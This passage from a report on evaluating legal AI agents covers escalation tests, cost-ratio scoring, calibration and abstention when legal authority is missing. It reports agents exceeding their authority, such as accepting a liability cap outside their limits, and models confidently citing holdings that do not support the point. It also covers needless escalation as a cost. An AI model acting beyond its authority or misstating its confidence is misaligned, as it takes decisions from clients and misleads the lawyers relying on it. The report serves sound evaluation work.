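Some of Harvey's contracting instructions tell the agent to escalate. Wording that hints less at the right answer can also have a large effect. Pochampally gave each model the same 48 decisions in five equivalent formats, and the share of cases in which a model chose to act varied by 4.2 to 52.5 percentage points, depending on the model. All ten models asked the user less often when they had to carry out the tasks with tools, under a prompt that never mentioned permission, than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from asking in 47.5% of cases to 4.2%. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the missing mention of permission may not explain the drop.

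The main test should use the prompt the company will use in practice. If that prompt gives the agent its task and playbook without a reminder about approvals, the test should leave the reminder out too. This is fair as long as the approval rules are in the file. A second run with a reminder will show how much the agent depends on it.

The agent also needs a working way to contact someone. Otherwise it can only leave a note in its final document, and the grader cannot tell whether it would have waited for an answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a suitable arrangement, in which the agent pauses, notifies a person by email or Slack and resumes once the person approves. In a test, a script or a member of staff can play the general counsel. The grader can then check the message log to see whether the agent sent the supplier anything about the cap before the reply arrived.

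Test designers should prepare the replies to an agent's questions as carefully as the documents. Pochampally answered every question with "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agent acted in 117 of 120 cases after a simple request for permission, but it acted after only a third of its questions about timing, which a yes does not answer. The person playing the general counsel should therefore answer the question the agent asked, and should sometimes refuse. A reply such as "No, insist on twelve months" also tests whether the agent carries out the decision it receives.

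The fact that makes escalation necessary (the trigger) may appear in the instructions or deep in the file. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) classifies 14 sources of pressure on an agent, based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Five arise in the user's instructions or settings and nine elsewhere in the working environment, so a test that puts every trigger in the instructions would miss most of them.

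Stated triggers may also be too easy. When Pochampally gave three models an explicit written rule, their accuracy was 97.3–100%, averaged across cases that called for acting and cases that called for asking. The supplier pair is already harder, since the agent must find the fee in the order form and divide the cap by it. The designer can make it harder still by adding an email in which the parties agree to raise the monthly fee to $22,000. The $240,000 cap then equals only 10.9 months' fees, although the liability clause is unchanged. The designer can also send the email after the agent has started work. In a legal benchmark from micro1, the record changes after the first assignment in 86% of matters.

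An agent that accepts this cap may have ignored its limit or missed the email. To find out which, the evaluator can run another version in which the file states that the cap equals 10.9 months' fees. If the agent escalates in that version but not in the original, it failed to find or combine the facts in the original, and better search may fix the problem. If it accepts the cap in both, better search will not help.

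### Faults that spoil the test

Some triggers are too obvious to miss. The playbook may print its approval rules in capitals, or the supplier may have changed only the one bad clause. To check for this, evaluators can borrow Pochampally's keyword rule and run a simple program that escalates any change containing words such as "liability" or "indemnity". If the program scores nearly as well as the agents, the test's wording is revealing the answers.

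Labels can also reflect one firm's habits. Suppose the lawyers who wrote the test always refer changes of governing law to a partner, but the playbook in the file treats New York law as routine. An agent that follows the playbook would fail for not knowing an unwritten custom. The designer should either write the custom into the playbook or change the label. RedlineBench reduces the influence of any one lawyer by having several attorneys open each negotiation independently and others respond, which produces several rubrics for the same stage. Checkers must also confirm that the right action differs between the two versions in a pair. In 12 DelegationBench pairs, one version removed the user's request for the action, but in eight of them a majority of the three annotators, all computer-science students, still favoured acting.

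The most damaging fault in a test of escalation is a criterion that awards points for merely mentioning a risk. Under the criterion "Notes that the liability cap is below the playbook minimum", an agent gets full credit even if it then accepts the cap, as the agent in the original supplier case did. Better criteria describe actions, such as asking the general counsel for a decision and waiting for it before replying about the cap. Penalties also help. In micro1's separate benchmark, 353 of the 2,236 criteria deduct points, and an escalation test could do the same for any redline that accepts a cap outside the agent's authority.

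Even a well-written criterion fails if the grader cannot see the evidence. While running LAB's main tasks for *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Vals AI found that the software that read submitted Word files did not preserve tracked changes, so the LLM graders could not properly see which text an agent had inserted or deleted. In a contract negotiation, those marks are often the only record of whether the agent accepted or rejected a term. Vals AI fixed the fault, but anyone building a similar test should first submit one redline that accepts a proposed term and another that leaves it open, and confirm that the grader tells them apart.

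### Keeping test items out of training data

Developers can train on any test they can download. *CS224R Final Writeup*, a Stanford student project, split LAB's 1,251 public tasks into a training set of 875 and two further sets of 188 each. The students kept related tasks in the same set, which stops a model from training on one task and then being tested on a close copy. Matched pairs need the same precaution, because a model that has trained on Version A may remember that the right answer was to accept the cap and repeat it in Version B.

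Harvey scores models on private tasks that mirror the practice areas and task types of the public set, according to *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026). Keeping the tasks private stops a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still learn the format. Harvey trained Tenet on about 1,750 matters built like LAB tasks. If every training matter contained one hidden approval problem, a model could learn to find something to escalate in every file. Test matters with nothing to escalate would reveal this habit. A company that builds its own test should also check that its contract bars the AI provider from training on the files the company submits.

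Outsiders cannot find the mistakes in a private test. Vals AI reports that Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from LAB's private set of 120 tasks and replaced a source document that did not match its task. Under all-pass scoring, a single unsolvable criterion makes a task impossible to pass, so these could have blocked as many as 17 tasks, or 14% of the set. Before anyone uses a private matter to score an agent, a lawyer from outside the drafting team should complete it using only the files and channels the agent will have.

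## Scoring the choice between acting and escalating

Each decision point in a test matter has a reference label, either act or escalate, and the agent does one or the other. The evaluator therefore sorts every decision into one of four outcomes.

| | Standard calls for escalation | Standard lets the agent decide |
|---|---|---|
| Agent escalates | Right escalation | Needless escalation |
| Agent acts | Missed escalation | Right action |

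A right action means only that the agent was right to decide without escalating. If it accepts a data-training clause that the playbook tells it to reject, it has negotiated badly but has not missed an escalation. Evaluators should record such errors separately, because the agent needs to improve its contract work rather than its judgement about when to escalate.

Recall is the share of decisions needing escalation that the agent escalated, and precision is the share of its escalations that the standard required. An evaluator needs both, because an agent can reach perfect recall by escalating everything and perfect precision by escalating only one obvious case. Precision also depends on the mix of decisions, which is why the same agent had much lower precision on the realistic test than on the balanced one.

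Suppose two agents review the same 200 issues, of which 40 need escalation.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations | 50 | 110 |
| Right escalations | 30 | 38 |
| Needless escalations | 20 | 72 |
| Missed escalations | 10 | 2 |
| Right actions | 140 | 88 |
| Precision | 60% | 35% |
| Recall | 75% | 95% |
| All decisions right | 85% | 63% |

Agent A has much higher overall accuracy, yet it kept five times as many decisions that it should have handed over. An unnecessary question to the general counsel lowers accuracy as much as an unauthorised concession to the supplier.

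Accuracy on straightforward cases can be even more misleading. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on invented healthcare episodes, such as a patient's message or a call to a nurse. The smallest model chose an acceptable action in 91% of the episodes with complete and consistent information, but missed 97% of all the escalations the researchers' policy required. One author wrote the labels and no clinician checked them, so the figures measure how well the models followed a written policy, which may differ from good medical practice.

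### Comparing agents at different cost ratios

To choose between the two agents, the evaluator needs to know c, the harm from a wrong action divided by the harm from one escalation. If each escalation adds 1 to an agent's penalty and each missed escalation adds c, agent A's penalty is 50 + 10c and agent B's is 110 + 2c. B therefore has the lower penalty when c is above 7.5.

It helps to add two agents that use no judgement at all, one that never escalates and one that always does.

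| Cost ratio (c) | Never escalates | Agent A | Agent B | Always escalates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 112 | 200 |
| 5 | 200 | 100 | 120 | 200 |
| 10 | 400 | 150 | 130 | 200 |
| 20 | 800 | 250 | 150 | 200 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 550 | 210 | 200 |

At ratios above 45, the company would do better to send everything to a lawyer than to rely on either agent's judgement. Below about 1.7, it would do better if the agent never escalated.

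Few companies know their cost ratio exactly, so the evaluator should publish results over a range. Medical researchers have done something similar since 2006 with decision curve analysis, which compares diagnostic tests across different views of how bad a missed disease is. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) advises recommending a test if it has the highest benefit across a range of preferences. Similarly, if a company's lawyers all put the ratio between 10 and 40, they can choose agent B without agreeing on a figure.

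The evaluator should also publish the formula, because the same ratio can favour different agents under different formulas. Zheng and colleagues add a point for every right decision, subtract one for a needless escalation and subtract five for a missed one. They then repeat the calculation with other penalties. With a penalty of 10 for a missed escalation, agent A would beat agent B by 170 − 20 − 100 = 50 points to 126 − 72 − 20 = 34, whereas in the table B does better at 10. Under their formula B overtakes A only when the penalty exceeds 12, because each needless escalation leaves an agent two points below what it would have scored by acting.

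Their results also show how much the choice of ratio matters. They built a simple program that overrode the models' decisions when an episode contained warning signs, such as conflicting records. It made two of the five models slightly worse at a ratio of 1:1 but improved all five at 3:1 and above. Even with the program, every model had a negative score at 20:1, and the lowest was −0.675 per episode. That is worse than escalating all 320 test episodes, of which 100 required it, which would have scored −0.375 at any ratio.

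### How sure an agent should be before it acts

The same two costs determine how confident an agent should be before it decides something itself. In *Act or Escalate?*, Matthew DosSantos DiSorbo and Harang Ju assume that escalating always costs the same amount of human time. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right and a fixed sum if it is wrong. If p is the probability that the agent is right, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × error cost. The agent should escalate when that exceeds the cost of escalating:

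escalation cost < (1 − p) × error cost

Dividing by the error cost and rearranging gives the threshold:

escalate when p < 1 − (escalation cost ÷ error cost)

Suppose a lawyer's review costs $100 and an error costs $2,000. The threshold is 1 − 100/2,000, or 95%, where acting and escalating have the same expected cost. An agent that is 90% likely to be right has an expected error cost of $200, which is more than the review, so it should escalate. At 97% the expected error cost is only $60, so it should act. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so it would be the same for a $10 review and a $200 error.

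*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) applies this rule to legal decisions and adds that the threshold should vary with the cost of the error. In the supplier contract, wrongly accepting a term might cost $20,000, while wrongly rejecting one might cost $500 for another round of negotiation. If a review costs $100, the agent should be 99.5% sure before accepting a term but only 80% sure before rejecting one. A single threshold for the whole contract would be too lax for accepting terms, too strict for rejecting them, or both.

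High thresholds are also hard to test. If an error would cost $100,000, the agent would need to be 99.9% certain before acting. To show with 95% confidence that an agent is right that often, an evaluator would need about 3,000 independent decisions with no errors. No company is likely to build a test that large for one type of clause, so for its most expensive errors it will have to rely on a fixed instruction to escalate.

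### Calibration

An evaluator cannot observe p directly and often has to use the agent's own estimate. That works only if the agent is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be right.

Overconfidence lowers the threshold an agent applies in practice. Suppose an agent overstates its chance of being right by five percentage points. It reports 95% when the true figure is 90%, so it acts whenever its real chance is at least 90%. At 90%, it accepts an expected loss of $200 to avoid a $100 review. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias reduces the effective threshold by the size of the bias, and that a larger bias in either direction costs more. An agent that understated its chances by five points would report 95% only when it was certain to be right, and would escalate everything else.

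Measured errors are larger than that. Saka gave two models the facts of 200 cases and asked them to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, which it had in half of them. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was about 16 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21 for GPT-5.5. Predicting a judgment is different from reviewing a contract, but gaps of that size would make a 95% threshold meaningless.

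Calibration can also fail when the mix of cases changes. Saka fed the models' scores into a formula that assumed the court's usual violation rate of about 90%, although the rate in the sample was 50%, and the calibration error rose to about 46 points. An evaluator who sets a threshold on a balanced test and then uses it on ordinary contracts risks a similar mistake in the opposite direction.

Recalibrating the scores and setting stricter thresholds on the full set of 1,000 cases made the system much safer. It decided 14% of cases itself, with 96.8% accuracy, and sent the rest to a human. Only 0.5% of all cases ended as errors that nobody reviewed. At $100 a review and $2,000 an error, the system would cost about $9,600 per 100 cases. The untuned version, which decided 29% of cases itself, would cost about $14,700, and reviewing every case would cost $10,000. The calibrated system would therefore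 save only about $400 per 100 cases over full review, before the cost of running the model. Saka works for a legal AI company, JudicialMind, and nobody has yet repeated the test on contract work.

### Ranking errors and setting the threshold

An agent with poor calibration may still be useful if it is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose it is wrong half the time, and reports 99% confidence on every right answer and 97% on every wrong one. Its calibration is terrible, but a company could catch every error by escalating anything below 98%.

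*Chinese Decision* (2026) reports this pattern in a family of three small models. The largest had a higher calibration error but was the best at ranking its own errors, so it was the best for deciding what to hand over. On legal decisions, the error rate averaged over different escalation rates was 13.81% for the middle-sized model and 7.59% for the largest. The practical advice is to set the threshold on labelled data from the application itself. A legal team would run the agent on its own closed contracts, check which confidence levels went with errors, and confirm the chosen threshold on contracts it had set aside.

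Some agents' stated confidence gives too little information to guide escalation. Zheng and colleagues found that the models' average stated confidence was between 83% and 95% and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. When they tuned a rule that used confidence alone, it changed none of the models' decisions. These models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and a larger model may do better, but an evaluator should check whether an agent's stated confidence differs between right and wrong decisions before basing an escalation rule on it.

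If the cost ratio is unknown, the evaluator can use a score that covers many thresholds. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) averages the results of answering or abstaining over every threshold from 0 to 100%. A correct answer at confidence s earns s points, and a wrong one earns s + ln(1 − s), where ln is the natural logarithm. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.9 points and a wrong one loses about 1.4. At 99%, a wrong answer loses about 3.6, so a few very confident errors can outweigh many correct answers. The researchers found that models with similar calibration errors could have very different scores for this reason.

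The standard version gives every threshold equal weight, which suits general comparisons better than legal ones. If a company puts its cost ratio between 10 and 50, the relevant thresholds run from 90% to 98%, which carry only 8% of the weight. Wu and colleagues allow for other weightings, and a legal evaluator should use one that concentrates on the range the company's lawyers consider plausible.

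### How eight models chose

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how models make this choice when the models know how accurate they are likely to be. They used eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would consider a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would prefer. The researchers knew the human decision in each case. None of these tasks was legal, nor was a fifth, on moral dilemmas, which they reported separately.

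Each test had two turns. In the first, the model received the case and usually an accuracy signal, a statement of how often a simple statistical rule was right in similar cases, such as "lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700". It then made a prediction. In the second turn, the model saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. Separating the turns let the researchers compare escalation rates at different levels of accuracy.

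The researchers summarised each model by its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. GPT-5-mini's was 53% and Qwen3.5-9B's was 56%, so both usually acted even when they were only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. GPT-5-nano's was 91% and Llama 4 Maverick's was 92%. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B had thresholds over 100%, so on the fitted line they would escalate more than half of decisions even at perfect accuracy. Some models' escalation rates rose and fell unevenly, so a threshold from a straight line is a rough summary. Model size did not predict caution, since the larger Qwen model had a higher threshold than the smaller one, while the larger GPT model had a lower one.

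The researchers then removed the accuracy signal and used each model's escalation rate to infer its implied estimate of its own accuracy. Models were overconfident in 201 (66%) of the 304 combinations of model and test condition. Averages hid some of the miscalibration. GPT-5-mini behaved as though it was 80% accurate, close to its real 78%, but its implied estimate was 38 points too low in one group of loan cases and 27 points too high in one group of Wikipedia comments. A legal team could miss similar errors by averaging an agent's calibration over employment, tax and supply contracts.

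Overconfidence and caution were also largely independent. Mixtral 8x7B was the most confident in its own accuracy but still escalated most decisions. An evaluator therefore cannot infer from frequent escalation that an agent has low confidence, and has to measure its confidence and its escalation threshold separately.

### Telling the model what an error costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two models that a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation, which gives a threshold of 75%. They counted how often each model made the choice that the rule required.

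| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With the cost ratio and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen improved substantially only when it was given the cost and could reason about it. With more reasoning alone, it made better predictions but escalated less, so it acted too often.

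Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and escalate if the result exceeded 1. It then made the right choice in 98.3–100% of cases, including 100% on the film task, which it had not been trained on. Without the signal, the model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and the share of right choices fell to about 84% on average and to 48–68% at a cost ratio of 4. The average overstates how well the model judged close cases, because the right choice is usually obvious at very high or very low ratios. In real contract work, agents aren't given a figure for how likely they are to be right, so the result without the signal is more relevant to law.

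Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested models without such a signal and found that costs affected their choices much less. They told models to answer or abstain on academic questions and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models abstained at almost the same low rate throughout, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence made little difference. They included GPT-5-mini, which had responded to costs in the other study. The most likely explanation is that a model can apply the cost rule more easily to a number it is given than to its own uncertainty.

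Wang and colleagues then decided for the models whether to answer, by applying the threshold to their stated confidence. This improved the average score of all ten models on a set of very hard questions with high penalties. GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But every score remained below zero, the score a model would have earned by never answering. A company can do the same by having software compare the agent's confidence with a threshold, although this cannot make up for confidence that is badly wrong.

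### Escalating partway through a task

In the studies so far, the model decides whether to escalate after it has an answer. A legal agent may have reason to ask earlier, for instance when it suspects at clause 3 of a forty-clause contract that an unfamiliar law governs the agreement. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) extends the cost rule to decisions made mid-task. A small model continually updates its estimate of how likely it is to succeed, and hands the task to a stronger model when the estimate falls too low. The expert is another model, so the study does not test escalation to a lawyer.

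Shaikh also drops the assumption that the expert is always right. Once the small model has finished its work, the threshold becomes the expert's probability of being right minus the ratio of the escalation cost to the error cost. If a reviewing lawyer is right 97% of the time, the 95% threshold in the earlier example falls to 92%. At that threshold, escalating has an expected cost of $160 ($100 plus a 3% chance of a $2,000 error), the same as acting with an 8% chance of that error.

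An agent that waits before escalating may do work that someone else has to repeat, but it also gathers more evidence. In a test on 257 programming tasks, the small model's estimate of success was no better than chance at the start and moderately informative by the end. Escalating 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through, raised accuracy from 62.3% to 74.7% with roughly the same amount of generated text. The test covered only one pair of models and one type of task, where automated tests could check every answer.

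The small model failed 97 tasks, and the stronger model also failed 43 of them. Questions that are hard for an agent may also be hard for the lawyer who receives them. If a lawyer is right on 97% of all questions but only 80% of those the agent escalates, a threshold based on the 97% figure will escalate too many questions. Evaluators should therefore measure reviewers' accuracy on the escalated decisions.

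### Where legal work does not fit the rule

The cost of a legal error is often a guess. Suppose an agent misreads a definition and accepts a $60,000 cap on a supplier's liability, believing the cap is $240,000. The mistake costs nothing unless the supplier causes a large loss. If there is a 1% chance of a loss of at least $240,000, the expected cost is 1% of the $180,000 shortfall, or $1,800, and the threshold for a $100 review is 94%. If the chance is 0.2%, the expected cost is $360 and the threshold is 72%. Two sensible lawyers could differ that much in their estimates of the chance. The cost of a review is not fixed either, since a general counsel who has already answered a hundred questions may approve the next one without reading it.

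It may be easier to ask lawyers for the threshold directly. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer was at least 20%. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a general counsel who cannot say what a misread clause would cost may know that she wants to see any decision with more than a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. Under the cost rule, this implies a ratio of 10. The evaluator can ask several lawyers and report results over the range of their answers.

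Average cost is a poor measure of errors that cannot be undone. A 1-in-20,000 chance of losing $2 million has the same expected cost as a $100 review, so the two score equally under the rule. But a small company that would not survive the loss should pay for the review. Likewise, the evaluator should not offset a missed limitation deadline or a loss of privilege against savings elsewhere.

Errors can also occur together. Suppose an agent is 97% sure how to read a clause that appears in 300 contracts. Considered separately, each contract has an expected error cost of $60, which is less than the $100 cost of a review, so the agent should act. But if its reading is wrong, the error costs $600,000 across all 300 contracts. One review would settle the question for every contract and remove an expected loss of $18,000. The evaluator should therefore treat a repeated question as a single decision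 with the combined cost, and check whether the agent recognises that it is the same question.

The cost rule also does not cover cases where the agent should escalate because it lacks authority. If the general counsel would have agreed to the cap in the original supplier case, the rule would treat the agent's acceptance as correct, with no penalty. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a similar limitation in LLM judges that may return a verdict of "conflicting". Confidence-based abstention cannot detect a conflict when the judge is confident in one side.

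Evaluators should therefore count authority breaches separately and keep them out of the cost total. Suppose agent B's two missed escalations were both settlement offers that it accepted, while agent A's ten were all doubtful clauses. At a cost ratio of 10, B would still have the lower total, despite having made two decisions that belonged to the client. The number of opportunities to breach also matters, because an agent that commits no breaches in 60 decisions that call for someone else's authority could still have a true breach rate as high as 5%.

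## Testing whether an agent holds back when legal authority is missing

A landlord's lawyer asks an agent for a case holding that a landlord can end a lease by email. The agent's research database has no such case, though it has one about notice by fax. The agent should report that it found nothing on email, and it may offer the fax case as the closest match. If it cites the fax case as authority on email, the lawyer receives a real case that does not support the argument.

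Abstention means declining to answer because the available material does not support an answer. To test it, an evaluator takes a question with a known authority, removes that authority from the material and checks whether the agent reports that it is missing or cites the nearest substitute.

Wrong citations of this kind are hard to catch. A database lookup can often expose an invented case, as *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) notes, but someone has to read a real case to find that it does not support the point. Such citations are also common. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations (invented or unsupported content). In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. Failed searches are one cause. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026), which tests systems that retrieve documents before answering,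 attributes most of their hallucinations to retrieval failures.

### Removing the right answer from the list

Demir's test uses CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US court opinions. In each passage, the court cites a case and states its holding, or what that case decided. CaseHOLD replaces the statement with a blank and gives five options, which are the court's own statement and four similarly worded holdings from other citations.

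Demir ran all 5,314 CaseHOLD test items as published, then again with a sixth option stating that none of the listed holdings was correct. In 1,670 items chosen at random, Demir also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct. The replacements were about as close in wording to the holdings they replaced as CaseHOLD's ordinary wrong options were, so they did not stand out.

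Four of the ten models were decision models, which use a language model but return a probability for each option instead of text. The other six were generative models, which write their answers, though in this test they could write only the letter of an option.

The wrong-pick rate is the share of items with no correct holding on the list for which the model picked a holding anyway. The false-abstention rate is the share of items with a correct holding on the list for which the model answered "none". Suppose 30 of 100 items have no correct holding. If a model picks a holding for 12 of those 30 and answers "none" for 7 of the other 70, its wrong-pick rate is 40% and its false-abstention rate is 10%. An evaluator needs both figures, as with precision and recall.

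| Model | Type | Accuracy on original items | Wrong-pick rate | False-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
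| Mistral Small 2603 | Generative | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

The generative models picked a holding in 38–86% of the items that had no correct one. Jev was the most cautious model, picking a holding in 30% of these items, but it also abstained on about one in four items that it could have answered. Accuracy on the original items did not reliably predict caution. Gemini and pplx-decider were almost equally accurate on those items, but pplx-decider made far more wrong picks when the correct holding was missing.

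Neither error rate counts cases where a model picks the wrong holding when the right one is on the list. Including those errors makes Jev look much less impressive. Demir's figures imply that Jev gave a wrong holding on about 18% of all items and Gemini on about 19%. Jev abstained on roughly 800 more answerable items than Gemini but gave only about 30 fewer wrong holdings. Evaluators should therefore report the total number of wrong holdings beside the two rates.

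Models have the same difficulty with statutes. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write 3,395 multiple-choice questions on South Korean fire-safety law, each of which requires two linked documents to answer. One question asks which definition of floor area applies when checking the size of a building's openings. The fire-safety decree leaves that definition to a building decree. When the researchers withheld the second document, the correct choice became "cannot be determined", and the prompt told the models to choose it if the evidence was insufficient. The five models tested chose it for only 43–72% of the questions. With both documents, they answered 79–86% correctly.

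The models in the Korean study answered 56–67% of the questions correctly without any documents, so some of their failures to abstain may have been correct answers from memory. A lawyer would still want the source, but the test cannot distinguish an unsupported answer from a false one. Demir's design avoids this problem because the altered items omit the court's actual holding from the list, so a correct guess is impossible.

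### Measuring calibration and coverage

A decision model's probabilities are most useful if they are well calibrated. To calculate the expected calibration error, the evaluator sorts answers into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|

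Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 22 (55%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points, or 0.08.

A model can have a low calibration error without being able to identify its own errors. If it reported 70% confidence in every answer and was right 70% of the time, its calibration error would be zero, but a lawyer could not tell from its confidence which answers to check. Demir therefore also measured how well the probability of "none" separated items with a correct holding from items without one. In 73–89% of pairs with one item of each kind, the decision models put a higher probability on "none" for the item without a correct holding, compared with 50% for guessing.

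An evaluator can also use these probabilities to plot a risk–coverage curve. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 25 wrong, but only 5 of its 50 most confident answers are wrong, and only 1 of its 20 most confident. If it gives only its most confident answers, its risk falls from 25% at full coverage to 10% at 50% coverage and 5% at 20% coverage.

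Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, explain why evaluators should compare systems at the same coverage, meaning the share of questions answered. In their example, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, so the first model's higher accuracy doesn't show that it is better at avoiding errors.

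### Using a second model to flag answers for review

Demir also tested whether a decision model could catch a generative model's errors. Under the veto policy, the system accepts the generative model's answer unless the decision model's probability of "none" exceeds a threshold. With a 40% threshold, for example, an item goes to a person if the decision model assigns a probability of 55% to "none". Under the agreement policy, the system accepts an answer only if both models choose the same option. A third policy uses the decision model alone when its confidence is high and calls the generative model for the rest, mainly to save money.

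Pairing Gemini with pplx-decider under the agreement policy halved wrong citations and raised model costs by about 1%. Demir measured this on 3,720 items not used to set the thresholds for the other policies.

| | Gemini alone | Gemini with agreement from pplx-decider |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Needless reviews | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| Correct outcomes | 78.5% | 78.0% |

In the remaining wrong citations, both models made the same mistake. The review figure understates a lawyer's workload because it counts only items whose correct holding was on the list. A lawyer would also have to research the items for which the system rightly gave no holding. Together, Demir's figures imply that 35–44% of items would reach the lawyer without a citation.

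Demir scores each policy by adding k points for each wrong citation and one point for each needless review, with k set to 1, 5 and 10. These values are illustrative, because Demir knows of no empirical estimate of how heavily to weigh a wrong citation against a needless review in legal research. The table gives the scores for 100 items and adds the option of sending every item to a lawyer, which creates about 69 needless reviews.

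| Cost ratio (k) | Gemini alone | Agreement policy | Everything to a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 22 | 69 |
| 5 | 95 | 60 | 69 |
| 10 | 187 | 107 | 69 |

Demir found that at a ratio of 1, a decision model alone was nearly as good as any combination. At 5, a combined policy was best for every pair of models. At 10, the best policy for most pairs sent more than half of the items for review and reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less. A firm with a ratio that high is close to having a lawyer check everything, and would get worse results from the agreement policy. Demir argues that the lawyer or firm should make this choice, since a wrong citation in an appellate brief may do far more harm than one in an internal note.

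### Stated confidence as a signal to escalate

Few agents return a probability for each option, so a company may tell its agent to escalate when unsure. A pilot by Demir suggests that this instruction would miss many errors. GPT-6 Luna answered 1,000 of the items and stated its confidence in each answer. It picked a holding in 60% of the items that had no correct one, with an average confidence of 0.91. Its calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same items.

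The model's stated confidence in its wrong picks averaged 0.91, so at least 55% of them must have had a stated confidence of 0.80 or more. If the company had told the model to escalate when its confidence was below 0.80, that instruction would have caught fewer than half of the wrong picks.

The scores were still useful. When Demir counted every answer scored below 0.90 as an abstention, wrong picks fell to about the same level as under the veto policy. But finding that cut-off requires labelled items, because answers the model scored at 0.90 were not right 90% of the time. A company that applied the cost threshold from *Act or Escalate?* directly to these scores would let through too many errors.

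Other research also supports using stated confidence to rank answers, but not as a literal probability. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that confidence and accuracy were strongly positively related overall, but that models were overconfident on logic questions from the US law school admission test and on harder tasks generally. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for agents and suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration errors of 0.44–0.47 on legal questions for GPT-4o mini, an older model that got about 61% of them wrong.

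An agent's stated confidence can depend on how the evaluator asks for it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), coding agents that reviewed finished work predicted success 73% of the time, when the true rate was 35%. Asking them to find bugs instead of verify the work reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. A legal team could similarly ask its agent to look for reasons a case does not support the point and then state its confidence, though this needs testing on legal work.

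*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal states contain well-calibrated information about accuracy that their stated confidence does not reflect. Those states may be a better signal, but a company that uses a model through a vendor's service usually cannot see them. Even good confidence scores reduce errors only if they affect what the agent does, as *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out, so the evaluator should score the decision to escalate as well as the confidence.

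### Whether prompting or training improves abstention

A model can reduce its errors by getting more answers right or by withholding more of its wrong ones. Zong and colleagues separated these effects by asking for a best guess whenever a model abstained. They used 14,267 factual questions, none designed to test law. In the full prompt, they asked the model to state its confidence and set a score of 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. They also included five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence.

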